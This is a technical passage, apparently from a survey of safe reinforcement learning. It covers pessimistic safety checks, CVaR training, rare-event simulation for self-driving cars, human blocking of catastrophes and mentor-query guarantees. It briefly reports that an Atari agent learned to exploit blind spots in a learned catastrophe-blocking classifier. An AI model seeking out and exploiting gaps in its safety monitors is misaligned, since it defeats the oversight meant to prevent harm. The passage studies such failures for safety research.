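The check asks what would happen if the learner took this one action and then followed the conservative policy. It adds the cost so far, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come:

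$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_{c,n}^{\hat{\pi}}(s_t,a_t)$$

If $\Phi$ is below the limit $d$, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it uses the conservative policy. Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has accumulated a cost of 10, and $\gamma^t = 0.8$. A predicted future cost of 15 gives $\Phi = 22$, so the robot takes the action. A prediction of 20 gives $\Phi = 26$, so it uses the conservative policy.

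To make the prediction pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$ to the cost of every step, where $\sigma_n$ is again the model's uncertainty, so it doesn't have to search for the worst plausible model. The exploring policy trains in simulated episodes. Each episode ends if it reaches a point where the check would have intervened, and the policy then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from there. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more another way. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to explore.

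The safety proof makes similar assumptions to ActSafe's and also requires the conservative policy to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start. Expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof sets

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{S}}})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $d_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the number of state variables and $\bar{C}$ is at least the largest cost per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar{C} = 1$, this comes to 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1. The fallback would take over almost everywhere until the model was extremely accurate. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead chose $\lambda$ and tested the effect of different values.

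In five simulated tasks where the conservative policy came from a slightly inaccurate simulator, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training on all of them. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, it earned roughly twice the conservative policy's reward and stayed within the limit.

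The simulated results generally measure cost as an average over 128 trajectories. An average suits a limit on expected cost but can miss rare harm. If one episode in 1,000 ended in an accident, 88% of 128-episode batches would contain no accidents. The method also assumes that the learner resets after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

### Risk aversion when the odds are known

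A common measure for a risk-averse learner is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. For a share $\alpha$ of outcomes and a continuous range of returns, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the return that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. On the shortcut, the worst 1% of trips are exactly the accidents, so the CVaR at 1% is −200. The worst 5% are the accidents and some of the clean trips:

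$$\frac{0.01 \times (-200) + 0.04 \times 1}{0.05} = -39.2$$

At 100%, the CVaR is the ordinary mean of −1.01. If only one trip in 1,000 ended in an accident, the mean would be about +0.8 but the CVaR at 1% would still be −19.1. A robot that maximised this measure would avoid a road that is good on average, even if its estimates were perfectly accurate.

Risk aversion also does not help the robot detect harm it has never encountered. If all its trips on the shortcut have been clean, the CVaR calculated from them is +1 at every level.

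### Why risk-averse training wastes data

The usual way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst share $\alpha$. With 400 episodes and $\alpha = 1\%$, the learner uses four and discards 396. This slows learning, and Greenberg, Chow and colleagues showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the discarded episodes may also include the behaviour the learner needs to find, a problem they call "blindness to success".

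Their example is a maze with a goal worth 16 points and a deduction of one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and has the better CVaR at 5%. A standard CVaR learner took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the goal nor the guard in any of the worst episodes, so they all scored −32 and gave the learner no signal for improvement.

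A larger batch does not help much. Suppose that 25% of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, and the learner uses the worst 5% of a batch of 400 episodes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping this trap within a million training steps is then below one in ten million.

Their remedy has two parts. The learner first trains on all episodes, so that it sees successful behaviour, and then gradually restricts training to the worst ones. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to bad results and produces them more often. To correct for this, the method weights each episode by its natural probability divided by its probability under the sampler. If a simulator raised the shortcut's accident rate from 1% to 20%, each accident would count for $0.01/0.2 = 0.05$ of an ordinary sample. The robot would see 20 times as many accidents without inflating its estimate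 of the road's danger.

Only the combination of gradual narrowing and the sampler learned the long path through the maze. Gradual narrowing alone led to the short path, and the sampler alone did not remove the blindness. In a driving game where the car ahead occasionally braked hard, the full method reduced the 1% CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR learner did worse on this measure than a learner that ignored risk.

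The sampler requires some control over the training conditions. The designers of the driving game knew that hard braking was possible and could make it more frequent. A sampler can't make a danger more frequent if the designers left it out.

### Replaying the worst outcomes

Risk aversion can also come from the choice of experiences to repeat. In Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, a Q-learning agent makes some of its updates from stored experience, with probabilities that favour actions with variable rewards and, for each such action, its worst results. Apart from a factor for different next states, the probability of replaying reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

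$$\mathrm{Var}\big(r(s,a)\big) \cdot \frac{e^{-\beta r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-\beta r'}}$$

where the sum covers the different rewards that the agent has seen after that action. The agent's estimates still converge if the replay probabilities settle down and the agent keeps trying every action, but they converge to the values of a distorted world in which bad results are more common.

Szlak and Shamir tested the replay scheme in two small grids. In the first, some moves on the direct route gave a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. The second had a cliff beside the shortest route, and one move in ten went in a random direction. In both grids, ordinary Q-learning took the risky route and the replay scheme learned a safer one.

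Two older methods each failed in one grid. Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm, which gives more weight to disappointing results than to pleasant surprises, succeeded in the first grid but failed at the cliff for every setting that Szlak and Shamir tried. The agent either walked along the edge or jumped off immediately, apparently because its estimates for the rest of the journey were too pessimistic. Gaskett's worst-case method was safe at the cliff but failed in the first grid, where moves always went where the agent intended, because it guarded against bad movements rather than bad rewards.

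The replay scheme has its own weakness with rare harm. While the shortcut's record is clean, its reward variance is zero and the scheme replays nothing from it. After an accident, nearly all replays of the shortcut are accidents. If half of all updates are replays and no other action has variable rewards, the formula gives the shortcut a long-run value of

$$0.5 \times (-1.01) + 0.5 \times (-200) \approx -100.5$$

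With one accident in 1,000 trips, the value would be about −99.6. The robot would rate the two roads as almost equally bad, although one is worth taking on average.

### A limit on average cost can hide severe harm

Expected cost does not distinguish rare severe harm from frequent mild harm. Suppose one driving policy brushes against a kerb 25 times in every episode, at a cost of 1 each time. Another does no harm in 99 episodes out of 100 and has a crash with a cost of 2,500 in the other. Both have an expected cost of 25 per episode, so a limit of 25 permits both. In the worst 1% of episodes, the average cost is 25 for the first policy and 2,500 for the second.

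*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which averages the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode. An episode with 20 separate one-step violations scores 1, while an episode with a single violation lasting 20 steps scores 20. The metric is useful when longer exposure does more damage, as with overheating. But a one-step crash also scores 1, however severe it is. Averaging can also hide rare cases, since a 100-step violation in one episode out of 100 adds only 1 to the average. A designer worried about rare crashes therefore still needs a measure of severity.

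### When every model has missed the same harm

A pessimistic bound protects the robot only if it stays wide where harm is possible but unseen. The methods differ in what keeps the bound wide. After 100 clean trips on the shortcut, they would give the following results:

| Source of caution | Result after 100 clean trips |
|---|---|
| Spread of the observed rewards | No uncertainty |
| Disagreement between cost critics that all fit the data | Almost no uncertainty |
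| Conservative critic, with a policy that matches the record | No correction |
| CVaR of the observed rewards | +1 |
| Replay weighted by variance | No replay |
| Upper limit on the accident rate | Accident rate up to 3%, value as low as −5 |

Disagreement between several networks is a reasonable warning in unfamiliar places, because each network starts with different weights and the data do little there to bring their predictions together. On a familiar road with no recorded accidents, the networks can all predict zero cost, as Wu and colleagues' critics did, and adding more networks does not help.

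Gaussian processes do not solve this problem either. Suppose the robot normally finishes within about 0.1 m of its predicted position, but one trip in 100 ends in a ditch 10 m away. After 100 clean trips, the model's uncertainty about the average finishing position could be about 0.01 m. If the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the ditch would be 100 standard deviations away, and landing in it would be practically impossible. The theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER assume noise of this kind, so they do not apply to this road, and a bound based on that assumption would give false confidence.

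The upper limit on the accident rate stays high because an accident counts as possible until the record rules it out. To use the limit, somebody has to know that accidents are possible and count them separately. The limit also falls slowly, so the robot needs 601 trips without an accident to show that the shortcut is worth taking.

The experiments give some evidence that disagreement works well in practice. Wendl and colleagues found it reliable, and SOOPER remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum action. But in these tasks, harm usually follows consistently from something in the state, such as being inside a hazard zone or going too fast, so a network can learn the rule from a few examples and apply it to new situations. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' comparison, however, the method with an ensemble of critics took longer to reach near-zero failures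 than the conservative critic did. A more cautious setting for the ensemble might have reduced the difference.

A direct test of the bound would remove every harmful episode from the training data, including the warm-up data, and then compare the bound with the true cost at known hazards in a simulator, in both familiar and unfamiliar states. Ordinary data alone would not be enough, because a bound that fails on one trip in 1,000 would pass most tests of 100 trips.

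### What caution costs

Excessive caution leads to false alarms, and the studies mostly measure this effect as lost reward. In the pendulum and cart tests, ActSafe earned less reward than the version without pessimism, and on the camera tasks it earned slightly less than a method that caused more harm. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that a stricter failure limit reduced failures but made reward grow more slowly. For SOOPER, a larger $\lambda$ made the learner keep to its limit more reliably and a smaller one gave higher reward, although the difference was modest on the task tested.

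The timing of the loss matters too. ActSafe's guarantee concerns the reward of the policy it finds after expansion, so the learner may earn almost nothing while it explores. SOOPER's guarantee covers the total reward lost over $N$ episodes, which is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and itself grows with $N$. The average loss per episode goes to zero under this bound only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. For complicated dynamics, the bound may therefore allow a large loss.

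The quality of the fallback also affects how much safety slows learning. In one test, Wendl and colleagues shrank the goal in a navigation task and compared SOOPER with a method whose fallback was to brake. Braking kept the robot within its safety limit, but the robot learned more slowly. SOOPER's fallback could already reach a larger goal, so the robot made some progress even when the check intervened.

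Wendl and colleagues counted how often the conservative policy took over and found that this became less frequent during training. This count includes both real dangers and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many interventions were unnecessary, and neither does lost reward. An experimenter with a simulator could separate real dangers from false alarms by copying the state at each intervention, letting the blocked action go ahead in many of the copies, and measuring the cost that follows.

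## Learning about harm from simulators, demonstrations and mentors

The robot needs about 600 trips without an accident to show that a good shortcut is safe, and on a bad one it will probably have an accident before it completes that many. It can avoid that accident by learning from a simulator, records of earlier harm, or a person who knows the road, but its estimate will then be only as good as the source.

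### Making accidents common in a simulator

Suppose a simulator reproduces the shortcut and lets the designers set the accident rate. If they raise it from 1% to 50%, the robot sees plenty of accidents, but the plain average of its rewards is about −99.5, because accidents are now 50 times too common. *Importance sampling*, the correction that Greenberg and colleagues used with their sampler, multiplies each reward by its true probability divided by its simulated one:

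$$w_{\text{accident}} = \frac{0.01}{0.50} = 0.02, \qquad w_{\text{success}} = \frac{0.99}{0.50} = 1.98$$

An accident now counts as −4 and a clean trip as +1.98. The mean is unchanged:

$$0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times 1.98 = -1.01$$

The variance, however, falls from about 400 to

$$0.5 \times (-4)^2 + 0.5 \times 1.98^2 - (-1.01)^2 \approx 8.9$$

One simulated trip is therefore worth about 45 real ones, and the robot is much less likely to think that the shortcut is worth taking:

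| Trips | Chance of a false-safe error, real trips | Chance of a false-safe error, simulated trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 17% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.04% |

Raising the simulated accident rate too far would undo the benefit. At a rate of 99.9%, clean trips become the rare events, each with a weight of 990, and the variance is about 980, higher than on the real road.

The correction also requires the true accident rate. If the designers believed the rate was one in 1,000, their weights would give a mean of about +0.8, and no number of simulated trips would reveal the mistake. On this road, the designers could have worked out by hand everything the robot learns from the simulator. Importance sampling is more useful when the designers know how often a failure starts but not what it leads to.

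### An algorithm that adjusts the accident rate

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed a method for problems of this kind. Their examples include a gust of wind that rolls a robot over and a broken link in a computer network. In their model, the next state $s'$ comes from one of two distributions:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon(s)\,g(s' \mid s)$$

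Here $f$ describes normal operation, $g$ describes what follows a rare event, and $\varepsilon(s)$ is the probability of a rare event in state $s$. The learner must know $\varepsilon$, but it needs to know neither $f$ nor $g$. The simulator uses a different rate, $\hat\varepsilon$, and the learner puts the resulting weight $w$ into the temporal-difference rule. In the simplest version of the algorithm, this gives

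$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,w\,(r + \gamma V(s')) - V(s)\,\big]$$

The simulated rate starts at one half and then adapts. For each state, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much rare events contribute to the state's value, $T(s)$, and how much ordinary events contribute, $U(s)$. It then sets

$$\hat\varepsilon(s) = \frac{|T(s)|}{|T(s)| + |U(s)|}$$

within limits that keep both kinds of event possible. On the shortcut, accidents contribute $0.01 \times (-200) = -2$ and clean trips contribute 0.99, so the rate settles at about 67%. The variance is then 7.9, the lowest that any simulated rate can achieve on this road.

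Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values when the learner stores them in a table. In small random worlds where a rare event occurred on one step in 1,000, their method was more accurate than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though they gave the ordinary learner 2,300 real steps for every simulated one. It also performed almost as well as an older algorithm that must know and control every transition probability.

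Their larger test was a telecommunications network that linked ten cities with no spare routes, so one broken link cut off part of the traffic. Each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm settled on simulating a failure of each link about every 54 days, and its estimate of the network's value converged quickly. The ordinary learner's estimate swung widely and took much longer to reach the same value. However, the method only evaluates a fixed policy, and the experiment did not extend to choosing a more robust network.

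### When the learner's own actions cause the harm

The action $a$ does not appear in $\varepsilon(s)$ or $g(s' \mid s)$. Omitting it is reasonable for a gust of wind but wrong for the shortcut, where the robot's choice of road determines whether it can have the accident. If the designers gave the depot a 1% accident rate whichever road the robot took, the safe route would appear to be worth $0.01 \times (-200) = -2$. The shortcut is worth −1.01, so the robot would prefer it. Its estimates would be correct for the simulator but would rank the real roads in the wrong order.

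One fix is to treat "on the shortcut" and "on the safe route" as separate states with their own accident rates. This works if the danger depends only on the road. If it also depends on how the robot drives, the accident rates change whenever the policy changes, and the designers no longer know the rates that the method requires.

They could estimate the rate by running the new policy in the simulator under natural conditions, but this is slow. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability $\mu$ with a relative error of $\epsilon$:

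$$N > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\epsilon^2}$$

Reaching an error of 10% takes 9,900 trips on the shortcut. If the failure probability is one in a billion, it takes about 100 billion runs.

A better solution is to change the rate of the events that lead to accidents. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on 2% of trips, and the robot brakes too late half the time. The designers make pedestrians step out on 50% of simulated trips, and give each trip where one does a weight of 0.04 (2% divided by 50%). About 250 of 1,000 simulated trips then end in an accident, but these count as 10, which gives the correct accident rate of 1%. If the robot drives more slowly and brakes too late only one time in ten, the same weights give a rate of 0.2%, and the shortcut would be worth about +0.6. The designers need to know how often pedestrians step out, but not how often the robot hits them.

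Xu, Huang and colleagues automated this approach in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021). Their method treats the environment as an opponent whose moves have known natural probabilities, and gradually learns which moves lead to failure. In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, the method needed 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. Its episodes were longer, so the reduction in time steps was smaller, about ninefold. It too evaluates a policy that has already finished training.

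### Rare scenes for self-driving cars

Road traffic is the most developed application, because dangerous events are so rare that ordinary test driving is slow (the "curse of rarity"). In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the traffic learned from the safety-critical ones, and used importance weights to estimate the crash rate in natural traffic. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

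*World Engine* (2026) uses dangerous scenes to make a self-driving car safer. It starts with a driving model trained to imitate recorded human driving, and replays the recordings to find scenes where the model would crash or leave the road. It then rebuilds each scene as a three-dimensional simulation with realistic camera images. A second model varies the behaviour of other road users, for example by making a car cut in more sharply. The driving model is then trained in these scenes through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour and with ordinary driving data so that it can still drive normally.

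The main experiment used nuPlan, a public collection of driving records. The method picked 5,340 difficult scenes from about 50,000 training scenes. The test used 288 other scenes of the same kind, each four seconds long. The car succeeded if it neither crashed nor left the road. The progress score measures how well it kept moving along its route.

| Further training | Success rate | Progress score |
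|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive practice, without varied traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive practice with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

More training alone did not help, and neither did recordings of the difficult scenes without practice in them. Synthetic replays produced nearly as many successes as the full method, but the car made much less progress, which suggests that it had become too timid and was reacting to false alarms. The success rate alone would not have shown this.

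*World Engine* estimates that matching the full method's gain with ordinary data would take about ten times as much data, although one chart's caption gives the figure as 14. Both figures are extrapolated well beyond the available data, since the largest training set was only about twice the size of the base model's.

The car was trained and tested in the same simulator, so some of the improvement may come from learning the simulator's peculiarities. Further tests with a commercial Huawei driving system partly address this. The base model had trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving, and further training reduced collisions by 45.5% in 643 simulated cases where another car cut in. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare situations fell by 15.8%. On real roads in Shanghai, the improved car drove about 200 km without an intervention, while the base model needed one. This comparison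 is very weak evidence, because a car that needs one intervention per 200 km on average has a 37% chance of needing none over that distance.

### Dangers that the simulator leaves out

*World Engine* can only rebuild recorded scenes. The paper lists this as a limitation, along with poor modelling of pedestrians and cyclists, and visual errors when the simulated car strays far from the recorded path.

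An omission in the simulator can turn an otherwise correct estimate into a false-safe error. Suppose 0.4% of trips on the shortcut end in a ditch and another 0.6% end when an old bridge gives way, but the simulator treats the bridge as solid. The simulated value of the road is then about +0.2, the same as with the crash sensor that missed 60% of accidents. More simulated trips or better importance weights would only make the robot more certain of this value. Real trips would expose the error, with about ten accidents per 1,000 trips instead of the predicted four, but the simulator was supposed to prevent those accidents.

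A simulator can also contain a danger that the sampling method never finds. Corso and colleagues point out that importance sampling is unbiased only if the sampler has some chance of producing every possible failure, but methods that search for failures often settle on a single kind. In a test with a pendulum-balancing controller, an earlier search method concentrated on one kind of failure, while Corso and colleagues used several samplers together and covered the range of failures much better. They also describe the standard precaution of drawing some samples from the natural distribution, which limits how badly a poor sampler can distort the estimate. This does not help with the bridge, because the simulator's natural distribution has no collapses either.

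### Learning from labelled and imagined harm

A learner can also use examples of harm from related tasks. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested this in grid mazes where the agent must cross rivers of lava and earns a reward only at the goal. They built on an earlier method that combines value estimates from similar mazes into a general guide to bad actions. The method labels an action unsafe if its value in the guide is below the average for that state. If three harmless actions have values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, it therefore labels the third unsafe. The rule labels at least one action unsafe in almost every state, and the agent stayed near its starting point and earned nothing.

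Doan and colleagues added a check that asks whether the state itself is dangerous, meaning that it is in the lava or one step away from it. They trained a neural network to turn each image of the maze into a list of 50 numbers, $z$, using labelled pairs of states and the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \|z_1 - z_2\|^2 & \text{if the labels match} \\ \max\big(0,\ 10 - \|z_1 - z_2\|^2\big) & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

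This pulls states with the same label together and pushes safe and dangerous ones at least $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ apart. During exploration, the agent measures the average distance between its current state and ten remembered dangerous states. It applies the restrictive rule about actions only if this average is below 2.5.

With the extra check, the agent reached the goal and earned more than the other methods in two of the three types of maze. It entered the lava much less often than agents without protection, but more often than the overcautious agent that never went anywhere. The evidence comes from only three training runs per method. Doan and colleagues had trained the guide on two of the three maze types and the state check on one of those, so only the third type was new to both.

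This check can miss new kinds of danger because it counts any state far from every remembered danger as safe. An agent trained on lava, for example, could classify a pit as safe.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to get labels for harm that has not happened. The learner first uses existing data to build a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses the model to invent behaviour for a person to score, and chooses to include behaviour that it currently expects to score very well. This is useful for false-safe errors, because the person can mark down an overrated action before the learner tries it.

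In a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, the resulting reward models recognised unsafe states and worked better in new settings than those trained by earlier methods. The people in these experiments were simulated, so the results do not show how reliably a real person would spot danger in an imperfect imagined scene. Such labels are also limited, because a person who sees an imagined accident on the shortcut can value it at −200 but cannot tell from the picture whether it happens on one trip in 100 or one in 1,000.

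### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games for about four hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. A classifier trained on these decisions then took over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning, while an ordinary learner went back to causing catastrophes because it forgot about them. When they were more complex, the method only reduced their number, because the agent found situations in which the classifier failed.

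The rarer the harm, the more human work is needed. If a classifier needs 100 examples of trips about to end in an accident, a person has to watch about 10,000 trips on the shortcut. At ten minutes a trip, that takes nearly 1,700 hours, and it would take ten times as long if accidents were ten times rarer. Saunders and colleagues likewise concluded that their method would need too much human labour in more demanding environments.

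The person can avoid most of this work by blocking the robot's choice of road instead of trying to prevent the accident at the last moment. Someone who already knows the bridge is weak can stop the robot at the turn on the first morning. This relies on general knowledge instead of fast reactions, and it also works for harm that nobody could stop once it had begun.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

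A learner could also ask a mentor for help when it needs it, so that nobody has to watch it all the time. The argument about irreversible harm assumes that a learner can get evidence about an action only by trying it. This assumption no longer holds if a mentor shows the learner what to do.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues worked out how many questions this takes. At each step the learner sees its state and may ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The main assumption, called *local generalization*, is that

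$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

In words, an action the mentor took in a similar situation $s'$ is nearly as safe in the current situation as the action the mentor would take now. Whether this holds depends on how one describes the situations. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would need descriptions that are far apart. The learner doesn't need to know $L$ or have such a description itself, but it must be able to tell how far its current state is from those it has asked the mentor about.

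Local generalization alone is not enough. Imagine that the possible states form a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the mentor always picks it. The other action is slightly risky, with a chance of catastrophe that rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section. Answers from one section say nothing about the next. A learner that asks in only a few sections has to guess in the rest, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its average risk per step is then about 1 in 80,000, but over a million steps its chance of survival is about

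$$e^{-1{,}000{,}000/80{,}000} \approx 0.000004$$

Plaut and colleagues used constructions of this kind to prove that any learner whose questions to its mentor become rare will, in some environments, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary, harmless conditions. A standard learning method can then predict what the mentor would do with few mistakes. Before acting on a prediction, the learner checks whether the mentor recommended the same action when asked about a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. Any mistaken action is therefore one that the mentor recommended in a similar situation, so the added risk is small.

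Plaut and colleagues later improved the method and extended it to learners that must also earn reward in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. The learner never sees a reward, so it behaves the same way whatever $\mu$ stands for. The safety bound therefore holds for every quantity that generalises locally, and the proof applies it to the probabilities of reaching different states. As a result, the average reward lost compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor.

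For the part of the result that concerns catastrophe, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows at most as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of variables that describe a state. The table leaves out the constants, which could be large.

| Variables | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
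| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

The added risk of catastrophe shrinks at about the same rate as the share of questions. Most of the questions in this calculation are random spot checks that keep the learning method accurate, and the rest come from unfamiliar states. As with the algorithm that abstains, the guarantee is practical only when a few numbers can describe the situation.

Two earlier results used Bayesian learners. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumed finite sets of states and possible worlds. By Plaut and colleagues' account, the average loss goes to zero as the learner gives more weight to the distant future. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed an agent that considers a set of plausible worlds and acts as if the worst of them were true, leaving exploration to the mentor. The chance that it asks the mentor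 for help goes to zero, and its expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's. However, this reward comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it does not count an earlier disaster. Such Bayesian calculations are rarely feasible in complex environments.

### When the mentor is wrong or absent

Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against its mentor, so their guarantee is nearly worthless if the mentor is bad. If an accident on the shortcut destroys the robot and the mentor takes the shortcut every day, a robot that copies the mentor perfectly has no regret but only a 2.5% chance of lasting a year. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better not to use such a system where no reliably safe mentor exists.

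A mentor can easily make this mistake. Someone who has driven the shortcut 50 times has a 61% chance of never having had an accident there, and may sincerely recommend it. Asking a mentor replaces the robot's sampling error with the mentor's. Asking helps most when the mentor has much more to go on than personal experience, such as accident statistics or an engineer's inspection of the bridge.

The proofs assume that the mentor follows one fixed rule from the known class, so they don't cover a mentor who occasionally gives a wrong answer when tired. The learner may also repeat the wrong answer in similar situations without asking again.

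Kosoy's result instead allows the mentor to be far from optimal, provided that all their actions are safe and they have some chance of taking the best one. The learner can then do better than its mentor in the long run. The result covers a cautious expert who occasionally takes the good road, but it no longer applies if the expert is confident enough to take the bad road occasionally.

In these models, a mentor is also always available to answer. A mentor responsible for 1,000 robots that each ask for help on 3% of their steps would get about 30 questions per step. Liaw and Plaut cite this difficulty as a reason to study learners that can abstain, and add that a robot may need to stay safe on its own until help arrives. The robot could park and wait, but it would have to do so much of the time early in training, when almost everything is unfamiliar.

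### Which mistakes each source corrects

The sources differ in which part of a false-safe error they remove.

| Source | What it corrects | What can still mislead the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a raised accident rate | Too few accidents in the sample, and high variance | A wrong figure for the true rate |
| Simulator with adjustable causes | Ignorance of the accident rate | Missing causes or wrong physics |
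| Scenes rebuilt from driving records | Too few near misses | Dangers that nobody has recorded |
| Learned safety check | Repeating known harms in each new task | New kinds of danger that count as safe |
| Imagined behaviour | Ignorance of how bad an outcome is | Ignorance of how often it happens |
| Human blocking | The first irreversible accident | Harm that the person doesn't foresee |
| Questions to a mentor | Having to try an action to learn about it | The mentor's own misjudgements |

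Some combinations of these sources cover what each one misses alone. For example, a person can score an imagined accident, and a simulator with realistic pedestrians can estimate how often it would happen. Neither would reveal the weak bridge, because finding it requires an inspection or a record from a similar road.

None of these sources removes the bias from picking the best-looking option. Suppose a simulator's physics is slightly wrong for each of the ten bad roads from earlier, with errors that average zero across roads and have a standard deviation of 1. Simulating a million trips per road would average out the random noise, but every trip on a road would repeat the same error, so the robot would still overrate the best-looking road by 1.54 on average. The Atari agent that found the classifier's blind spots exploited errors in much the same way. The designers can check for this bias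 by testing the chosen road in a second simulator built by a different team. If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for that road will average the true value of −0.5. The check will miss the error if both teams wrongly assumed that the bridge was solid.
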